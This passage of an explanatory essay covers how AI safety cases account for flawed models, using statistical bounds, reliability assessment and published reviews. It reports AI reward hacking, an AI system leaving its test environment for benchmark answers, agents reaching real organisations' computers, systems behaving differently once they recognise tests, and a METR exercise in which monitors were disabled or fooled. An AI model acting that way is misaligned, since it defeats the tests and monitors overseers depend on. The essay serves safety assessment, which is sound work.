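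The bound is loose to begin with. In the experiments, δ was 3 percent and ε was 2 percent, which makes the allowance for sample size 7.6 percentage points even with 512 past debates. If the leading answer had been right in all 512, the rule still couldn't certify a reliability above 92.4 percent. It can act only if the user accepts a limit of at least 12.6 percent on wrong actions. The measured results were much better than the bound. On the benchmarks where the rule acted, wrong actions were only 9 to 12 percent of the permitted amount. The rule handled up to 84 percent of the questions without a person, and its accuracy on those questions reached 96 percent.

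Wang and colleagues propose tests that can expose a failure of A or B, but passing them doesn't show that the assumptions hold, so someone still has to supply the two probabilities. The bound also assumes that new questions come from the same source as the old ones, but it has no term for the possibility that they don't. The experiments met this condition by splitting each benchmark at random into past and new questions, but a deployed agent's users can start asking about something else at any time.

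## What changes when someone, or the AI itself, searches for the gap?

An attacker would choose questions because the old data are misleading about them, and an AI agent rewarded for high scores can end up doing the same. Users who start asking about something new don't select their questions this way. Bridge engineers rarely have this problem. If they underestimate the stress on one joint, their mistake doesn't cause the wind to concentrate there.

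Suppose the holiday assistant can book the same room through 50 providers, all of which charge the same total price. The programmers' price model is exact for 49 of them, but the last one hides 30 euros of its price in an unlisted fee. If the assistant picks providers at random, the model underestimates the bill by an average of 60 cents per booking. If it searches for the lowest listed price, it always picks the provider with the hidden fee, and the model underestimates every bill by 30 euros. The assistant doesn't need to know about the fee, because searching for a good score is enough to turn a small average error into the largest error available.

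### Choosing the best-looking candidate

Developers search in this way whenever they train many versions of a system and keep the best. Suppose every version of the assistant overspends on 6 percent of trips, and the developers estimate each version's rate with a simulator. The simulator's errors are independent, average zero, and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The version that looks safest is probably one whose rate the simulator understates the most. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5σ, and the largest of a million about 4.9σ. If σ is one percentage point, the best of 100 versions seems to overspend on about 3.5 percent of trips, and the best of a million on about 1.1 percent.

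Real versions also differ in how safe they are, so choosing among them has some value. If the real differences follow a bell curve with the same σ, about half of the chosen version's apparent advantage is real.

The bell curve is a mild case because very large errors are rare. Suppose instead that one version in 10,000 exploits a bug that makes it look perfect in the simulator. If the developers choose from 100 candidates, they have about a 1 percent chance of picking such a version. If they choose from a million, about 100 candidates will exploit the bug, and the developers will almost certainly pick one of them.

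If the errors come from simulating too few trips, the developers can correct the estimate by testing the winner on new simulated trips. This doesn't work for the bug, because the winner will exploit it again in every new run of the same simulator, so the developers need evidence from outside that simulator.

### Agents that exploit learned models

Many AI agents practise in a world model that a neural network has learned from data. *RENEW* (2026), which proposes using preferences to repair such models, describes exploitation as the central weakness of practising this way. An agent can find actions whose results the model predicts wrongly and earn high rewards in the model that it wouldn't get in reality.

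In 2018, for example, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom by having it practise in a neural network's imitation of the game. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters in the imitation from producing fireballs at all. It survived for nearly 2,100 time steps in the imitation but fewer than 200 in the real game, about as long as an agent that moves at random. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the imitation more random, the trick stopped working reliably, and the agent learned to last about 1,100 steps in the real game.

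*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. A model can be inaccurate without being exploitable. For example, one that underestimates every provider's price by 5 euros still ranks the providers correctly. But if an agent can adjust its policy by arbitrarily small amounts, any model that ranks policies differently from reality is exploitable unless it rates all policies the same.

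To see why, imagine two maps of all possible policies. Height shows a policy's predicted value on the first map and its real value on the second. Unless uphill is the same direction everywhere on both maps, some step somewhere leads up on the first and down on the second.

This doesn't establish how large the reversal is or whether training will find it. The paper also uses Lobel and Parr's bound to derive a "safe horizon" within which a looser guarantee holds. The basic reason is that if the model's estimate of every policy's value is off by at most Δ, a policy that looks better than another by more than 2Δ is better. With exact rewards and a transition error of 0.001 per step, Δ is about 0.09 out of a possible 10 for runs with an effective length of 10. For an effective length of 10,000, the bound allows an error of nearly the whole range of possible values, so no apparent advantage is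 large enough to trust.

Results from *Dream-MPC* (2026) fit this. Its agent plans a few steps ahead in a learned model and replans after every step. When the agent had to swing up a two-part pendulum, the predicted and actual rewards differed little. The paper gives the short horizon and constant replanning as probable reasons. This was a single task with 30 test episodes, but it suggests that a model can be exploitable in theory and still work well for an agent that doesn't search far.

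### A store that kept nothing

Programs that AI agents write can exploit a test in the same way. Krentsel and colleagues asked an AI optimizer to speed up a *key-value store*, a program that saves each value under a name, the key, and returns it on request. The new version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. The benchmark had generated them with a predictable formula, so the program kept only the formula's starting number and recalculated each value when it was needed. The program would have returned the wrong data for a real entry, such as a customer's address.

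A requirement gap and a model gap made this possible. The requirements left out the rule that the store must preserve whatever its clients give it, and the test environment contained only predictable values. A machine-checked proof wouldn't have helped, because the program returned the right value in every case the model allowed. Krentsel and colleagues would add the missing requirement, test with unpredictable values, and run a monitor that compares what the store returns with what clients wrote.

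They call a case reward hacking when an optimizer selects a program *because* its score benefits from one of these gaps. A timing bug that happens to slip through the tests doesn't count. If an agent removes the locks that prevent such a bug to make the program faster, and the test workload is too light to expose it, that does count. Their other examples are quite varied:

| Case | What happened | What was missing or wrong |
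|---|---|---|
| Sharing work among a network's "experts" | An optimizer improved its balance score by giving some experts no work | The requirements didn't say that every expert must serve |
| SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software | 7.8 percent of "correct" repairs fail the original developers' own tests | Vague task descriptions, mismatched software environments and tests that accept too much |
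| The break-in at Hugging Face | An OpenAI system left its test environment to look for a benchmark's answers | The task didn't say that answers had to be worked out inside, and the testers wrongly assumed isolation |
| Claude systems in hacking exercises | In three of 141,006 runs, they reached real organisations' computers and continued the exercise | No instruction to stop when the surroundings contradicted the prompt, and a misconfigured connection |

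Krentsel and colleagues see reward hacking in all of these except SWE-bench, where they attribute the failures to faulty tasks and tests.

Extra reviewers may not notice such gaps because they work from the same requirements and description of the environment. Keeping some test inputs secret until the end makes it harder for an agent to fit its program to the test. But in the key-value case, secret inputs generated by the same formula would have been just as easy to regenerate.

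### How cryptographers live with a false model

Cryptographers have always had to assume that somebody is searching for the gap. Many of their schemes use a *hash function*, a public program that turns any text into a short, random-looking string. In the *random oracle model*, they replace it with an imaginary box that gives a truly random answer to each new text and repeats that answer if given the same text again. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, who formulated the method, warned that a proof about the box doesn't guarantee that a scheme using a real hash function is secure. Many people still believed that an attack would have to exploit a flaw in the particular hash function, and that a better function would therefore stop it.

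*The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) showed that this belief is false. A simplified version of its counterexample takes a secure signature scheme and adds a rule. Before signing a message, the scheme treats the message as a program, runs it on its own text, and compares the result with the hash of that text. If the two match, the scheme reveals its secret key. With a random oracle, nobody can write a program that predicts the oracle's answer, so the two practically never match and the scheme is secure. But a real hash function is a program, so an attacker can submit its code as the message, and the two results will match. Changing the hash function doesn't help, because the attacker can submit the new code instead.

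Nobody would use a signature scheme with this rule, but in 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov found an attack on a standard method for proving that a computer has run a program correctly. In the interactive version of such a proof, a verifier asks random questions that the prover can't foresee. The *Fiat-Shamir* technique has the prover calculate the questions by hashing its own earlier messages, so that anyone can check the proof later. The researchers wrote a program that computes the same hash internally, which let them prepare for the questions and "prove" a false result about the program. The cryptography blog post *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)* describes the attack as real, "albeit wildly contrived", though only the program was contrived, not the proof method.

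Cryptographers keep using random-oracle proofs because they rule out a large class of attacks. Any attack that only feeds texts into the hash function and reads the outputs would also work against the random oracle, so a proof that the scheme is secure with the oracle excludes it. Schemes with such proofs are also often simpler and faster than schemes that avoid the assumption. So far, the method itself has failed only when someone built a scheme or program to make it fail.

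This last reason is much weaker for AI safety proofs. A store that recalculates test values from a starting number is contrived too, yet an optimizer found it though nobody asked for a trick. Cryptographers have also spent decades attacking the few hash functions in common use. No idealized model of an AI system has a comparable record of surviving attacks.

### When the system can recognise a test

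Test measurements may not describe real use if the system can tell when it is being tested. It doesn't need to be an advanced AI to do this. In 2015, American regulators found that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. Repeating the laboratory tests would not have shown how much the cars emitted on the road.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested (*evaluation awareness*) than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects tests to become more misleading over time. OpenAI's earlier system card for GPT-6 Astra cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

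Recognising a test seems to change some systems' behaviour more than others'. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's systems a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment with a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.

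Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six AI systems, acting as agents, respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The line in peralice's experiment also gave a purpose, which may be part of why it had an effect. Developers can't assume that tests always make a system look better than it is in real use, or correct all test results by a fixed amount.

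Even a large sample of tests can provide little evidence of safety if the system recognises them as tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its behaviour came from tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9 percent of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of those from real use. A system that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily behave differently during one. But if a system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and recognises 99 percent of them, then only 30,000 of three million runs without a failure are informative. They rule out failure rates above about one in 10,000, rather than one in a million.

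### What would make the tests informative again

One solution is to make tests that the system can't distinguish from real use. This works for much the same reason as a limit on total variation distance. If every detector, including one built from the system itself, flags real cases and test cases at rates that differ by at most *D*, then the system's rates of misbehaviour in the two can also differ by at most *D*. A larger difference could be used to tell them apart.

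Williams and colleagues come fairly close to such tests by taking the openings of real conversations with an older system and having the new system write the next reply. The detector classified 5.12 percent of these simulated conversations as tests, which differs from the figure for real conversations by 0.26 percentage points. *D* could be larger than that, since a better detector might find a bigger difference. Even if *D* were 0.26 percentage points, tests with no failures would show only that the real failure rate is at most about 0.26 percent, which is far too high for a serious harm.

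The forecasts from this method were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates that Williams and colleagues later measured in real use. Their largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on how often it used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, not from changes in what users asked. These differences are another example of the model gap, but one that engineers can work on. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

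Agents that use tools are harder to simulate. A realistic test needs files, websites and other services that respond as the real ones would, but letting an unreleased system act on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another AI system imitate the tools. After they gave it copies of the relevant code, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services, a detector could no longer reliably tell the simulated sequences from real ones. Even a realistic simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a disaster that happens once in 10 million.

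Developers can also release a system to a few users first and measure what it does. These are real cases, so the system has no test to recognise, but the data are weak evidence about behaviour that depends on something that hasn't happened yet. The holiday ledger's proof doesn't depend on the assistant's behaviour, so it holds whether or not the assistant knows it is being tested. But the assistant may find whichever provider breaks its promise about charges, so the limit on overcharges has to hold for every provider it can reach, not just on average.

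## How should a safety case count the chance that its model is wrong?

However carefully the holiday assistant's programmers check the providers, they can't be certain that every provider will keep its promise about charges. If they want to give the family a single probability of overspending, it has to include the chance that their own argument is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, do this with a standard rule of probability:

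P(harm) = P(harm | sound) · P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) · P(unsound).

An argument is "sound" here if it contains no mistake that matters, which includes its adequacy claim. Suppose a proof puts the risk of overspending at one in a billion per booking. The programmers think there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is unsound, and that a booking would then have a 1 percent chance of going over the limit. The total is

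0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. Improving the proof to one in a trillion would change almost nothing, while halving either of the other two figures would halve the total. The same holds for an absolute proof, which only makes the first term zero.

Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but they point out that when an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that they were wrong and that people should take such estimates at face value, the remaining 10 percent would still make a large difference. Their main example uses one in 1,000 both for the chance that the argument is wrong and for the risk if it is. In that example, the estimate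 would rise from one in a billion to about one in 10 million instead of one in a million.

### Where the figures could come from

Past mistakes give a rough idea of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a study of a large biomedical database in which journals had retracted about six papers in 100,000. The study estimated that the retraction rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though they know lives are at stake.

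None of these figures is about safety proofs, and a proof checker prevents most slips in arithmetic. Ord and colleagues divide possible mistakes into those in the theory, the model and the calculation. If the chances of a mistake in these are 0.1, 1 and 0.1 percent, the total is about 1.2 percent, and perfect checking of the calculation only reduces it to 1.1 percent. A mistake in the model led the designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test, to predict 4 to 8 megatons when the bomb released 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

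Small chances of error add up over a long safety argument. An argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would be unsound with a probability of about 0.3 percent. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the argument. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate figure for the risk of harm when the argument is unsound.

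The estimates of P(unsound) and P(harm | unsound) have to use the same definition of "unsound". In all three of the verified distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined, the proof relied on at least one false assumption. If any false assumption makes an argument unsound, P(unsound) for similar systems is close to 100 percent, but P(harm | unsound) is low because most of these flaws would rarely cause harm. If only serious flaws count, P(unsound) is much lower and P(harm | unsound) much higher. A developer who takes the low figure from each definition will greatly underestimate the total risk.

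### Assuming the worst about an unknown flaw

P(harm | unsound) is especially hard to estimate because it concerns a flaw that nobody has found. *Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids the need to guess it. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, considers every prior consistent with those beliefs, and reports the worst result from any of these priors.

Suppose the programmers are 99 percent sure that the holiday ledger's gate is flawless, in which case no booking can overspend. They have no opinion about how often a flawed gate would let an overspend through. They then observe 1,000 bookings without one. If a flawed gate fails at a rate *x*, the probability that the next booking overspends is

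0.01 · *x*(1 − *x*)¹⁰⁰⁰ / (0.99 + 0.01 · (1 − *x*)¹⁰⁰⁰).

If *x* were large, the gate would almost certainly have failed already, and if *x* is tiny, the next booking is probably fine anyway. The risk is highest when *x* is about one in 1,000, where it is about one in 270,000. The 1,000 bookings would not be enough without the 99 percent belief, because the allowed priors would then include one that makes it practically certain that nearly every booking overspends, whatever the data. A single overspend would also remove the bound, because it would rule out a flawless gate and the programmers have stated no other belief that limits *x*.

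The worst prior depends on the claim. For the risk of at least one overspend in the next million bookings, the worst flaw causes about seven failures per million bookings, far fewer than the one in 1,000 from the first calculation. The risk is then just under 1 percent, so the clean record has hardly reduced it. Reusing the earlier flaw rate would give only 0.4 percent. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that reusing the worst prior from another claim always makes the result too optimistic.

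Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many more trials this caution requires. An assessor who considers all failure rates equally likely needs 4,602 successful trials to be about 99 percent sure that the next 46 will succeed too. A second assessor agrees with the first about only three probabilities: that the failure rate is below one in a million, that it is between one in a million and one in 10,000, and that it is above one in 10,000. This assessor needs 46,861 successful trials to be equally sure. The tenfold difference comes entirely from details of the first assessor's prior that may not have been based on evidence.

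The method is conservative about the prior, but it assumes that trials are independent and that the failure rate stays the same. Salako and Muhammad report earlier work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect. An AI system that behaves differently when it recognises a test would depart much further from these assumptions.

### A tested system with a simple backup

Developers can also reduce P(harm | unsound) by adding a second safeguard. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, examine how much credit a second safeguard deserves. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands. The backup is much simpler and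 doesn't use software.

If each of two ordinary systems, or *channels*, fails on one demand in 1,000, it is tempting to multiply the rates and claim one in a million. But some demands are harder than others. Suppose one demand in 100 is difficult, and each channel fails on 10 percent of the difficult demands and none of the rest. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. Even if the channels fail independently on any given demand, both fail on

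0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the product. In general, the correct rate is the product plus the covariance of the two channels' difficulties, which people seldom know.

Littlewood and Rushby show that multiplication does work if one channel is simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail at all. Let *p*_A be the fraction of demands on which the complex channel A fails, and *p*_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The two channels can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands at once, so its imperfection gives no information about whether A fails on this particular one. Therefore

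P(both fail) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

If the holiday assistant tries to overspend on one booking in 1,000, and the gate has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the chance that an overspend gets through on a given booking is at most one in 100,000. The gate's proof is evidence that the gate is perfect, but not conclusive evidence, because the specification may be wrong.

The product rule seems well suited to a complicated AI system behind a simple verified gate, but it assumes that the gate's imperfection doesn't make the system's failures more likely. That assumption can fail here. Unlike a nuclear protection system, which doesn't look for flaws in its backup, an assistant that searches for low listed prices may find a flaw in the gate and then use it on every booking. The bound can then rise from one in 100,000 to the full 1 percent. Programmers who use the rule for an AI agent therefore need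 to know how often the agent would overspend with a faulty gate, which they can't learn by testing it with a good one.

Both channels may also share a mistake. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel could not get its commands to the pumps. A separate component could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same mistaken idea of what made a fuel computer "healthy".

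They allow for such mistakes by adding a probability *C* that something defeats both channels at once:

P(both fail) ≤ *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B.

For a well-designed system they suggest a *C* of one in 100,000, which is also the limit British nuclear assessors recommend for claims about common causes. With the earlier values of *p*_A and *p*_B, the total is two in 100,000. If both fell to one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000. For an AI system behind a gate, *C* includes everything about the world that the designers of the system and the designers of the gate both left out.

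The assessor doesn't know *p*_A and *p*_B exactly either. In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012) consider an assessor who is 95 percent confident that *p*_A is below one in 100,000 and 95 percent confident that *p*_B is below one in 100. If nothing is known about how the two doubts are related, the bound is about 5 percent, because both doubts may be justified together and the system may then always fail. Firm upper limits on *p*_A and *p*_B lower the bound a great deal, even if they are loose. If the assessor is also certain that *p*_A is below one in 1,000 and *p*_B is below one in 10, the bound falls to about one in 200,000.

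### Two arguments that share a model

The same difficulty arises when developers support a claim with two arguments. If each has a 1 percent chance of being unsound and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is one in 10,000. But suppose both rely on the same idealized model, and the chance that this model is wrong accounts for 0.9 of each argument's 1 percent. Then the chance that both are unsound is about 0.9 percent, almost as high as with one argument. Similarly, checking a proof with two programs protects against a bug in one of them, but not against an error in the model, because both checks assume the same model.

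Physicists did better when they assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole. They argued that such a black hole would evaporate. If it didn't evaporate, they argued, it would keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have created similar black holes that became trapped in the Earth without destroying it. If it were both stable and neutral, either it would grow too slowly to matter or black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument was meant to hold if the one before it failed. Ord and colleagues consider the combination significantly stronger than any of its parts, though they wanted more work on the chance of a flaw.

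*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even three good arguments can't justify using that as the final figure, because the chance that all three share a mistake is surely larger. For an AI system, a proof about a gate and an experiment with real payments are a better pair than two proofs about the same ledger, since the experiment can reveal a fee that the ledger omits.

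### Probabilities or judgements?

Many doubts in a safety case can't be assessed from failure rates because none are available. Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed for safety cases, therefore relies on judgement. It aims for *indefeasible confidence*, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Assessors search the argument for defeaters and try to resolve each one by finding evidence, correcting the argument or changing the system. Any that remain become *residual doubts*, and somebody has to assess their risk, report it to the decision-makers and get it accepted.

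Writing each doubt next to the step it threatens makes it harder to hide in an average. If the programmers write "a provider may add fees" beside a step, a reviewer can ask what they did about it. A reviewer who sees only a 1 percent allowance for "unsoundness" can't tell whether anyone thought of fees.

Whether a doubt is negligible depends on the limit it is compared with. A one in a million chance of an unexpected fee is negligible if the family accepts a risk of one in 1,000, but not if the safety case claims one in a billion. Negligible doubts can also add up, since a hundred doubts of one in 100,000 each may together amount to one in 1,000. It therefore seems best to list specific doubts, put at least a rough upper limit on their total, and claim a final figure no lower than the assessors' doubt about what they have overlooked. British claim limits work roughly like this. Assessors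 often refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, whatever the calculation gives. Such a limit is a convention, and it can't reveal what the model leaves out, which is the source of what nuclear engineers call completeness uncertainty. But it does stop assessors from treating a proof about the model as near-certainty that the deployed system is safe.

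### A safety case without a stated model

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The company reasoned that the system would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests indicate the system lacks at least one of these.

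Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument using Assurance 2.0. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and for being unusually open about its structure and possible defeaters. But the published case contained no model of the system or its surroundings, and it did not make clear whether the claim covered the language system alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a few research teams or by about 185,000 Google employees, some of whom maintain Android and Search.

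Failing to state a model is a more basic problem for a safety case than having a wrong one. Without a stated model, nobody can work out what the model leaves out, so nobody can meaningfully estimate P(unsound). If someone connects the system to a new tool, nobody can tell from the case whether the argument still applies.

Barrett and colleagues also looked for harm that required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars after a software error sent out millions of orders within 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike case is well above the reviewers' threshold of a billion dollars for severe harm, but Knight Capital's loss is below it. These cases undermine the premise that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, though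 they were accidents and so don't show that a scheming AI system could do the same.

The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini does badly on tasks like those in the tests, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the relevant abilities in real use. They didn't give numerical probabilities because the tests overlapped, the numbers would have been highly subjective, and numbers would not have settled the main dispute, which was whether the results carry over to deployment.

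### When safety depends on limited abilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explicitly claims that its analysis is adequate: "Threat modeling is sufficient." Its other claims use verbal probabilities. For example, hidden and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and if it exists, Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent it from causing a catastrophe. If the first phrase meant 5 percent and the second 60 percent, these two claims would leave a 2 percent risk. The case would then have to rely heavily on its other claims, such as that the systems probably lack strong covert abilities.

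The evaluation organisation METR reached a similar view of what supports the conclusion. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low in July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the systems' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

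The system's limited abilities keep P(harm | unsound) low. The model may leave out a lot, but the system can't yet do much with what is left out. If a more capable successor raised P(harm | unsound) from 1 percent to 50 percent, the total in the opening example would rise from one in 10,000 to one in 200, even with the same proof and the same doubt about it.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment that shows how a safeguard can depend on an AI system's inability to plan an attack without writing anything down. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing a misbehaving AI system, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current AI systems would find such an attack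 very hard. That conclusion would not apply to a system that could plan the attack without writing anything down.

That limit may not last long. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July systems was low. It also thought it plausible that these systems had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

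### Safety cases that expect updates

The DeepMind case relies on the AI lacking certain abilities, but Barrett and colleagues point out that AI developers are deliberately improving some of them. They recommend specifying how long such a case is valid and which observations would invalidate it.

Traditional safety cases assume that engineers settle on a design and reopen the argument when they change it. But a company may build its product on another company's language model, which can change without notice. To handle frequent changes, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that updates the safety case after each round of design or testing, a second tool for government or accredited reviewers to check it, and a registry of approved versions. It also proposes linking claims to live measurements, so that a worse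 result can reopen the argument.

Automatic updates help with doubts that somebody has already written down, but they don't settle which old evidence still counts. After the 1,000 clean bookings, the risk for the next booking was at most one in 270,000. If the programmers then replace the assistant, the new one may send requests to the gate that the old one never sent. The 99 percent confidence in the gate may still be justified, but a cautious assessor would reset the count of clean bookings to zero, and the bound would return to 1 percent.

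After a failure, it is more conservative to keep the old record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start a new count, as developers often do. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright that shows this. On that assumption, the assessor who needed 4,602 trials without a failure needs 9,229 in total if one of them fails, and the more cautious assessor needs 52,320.
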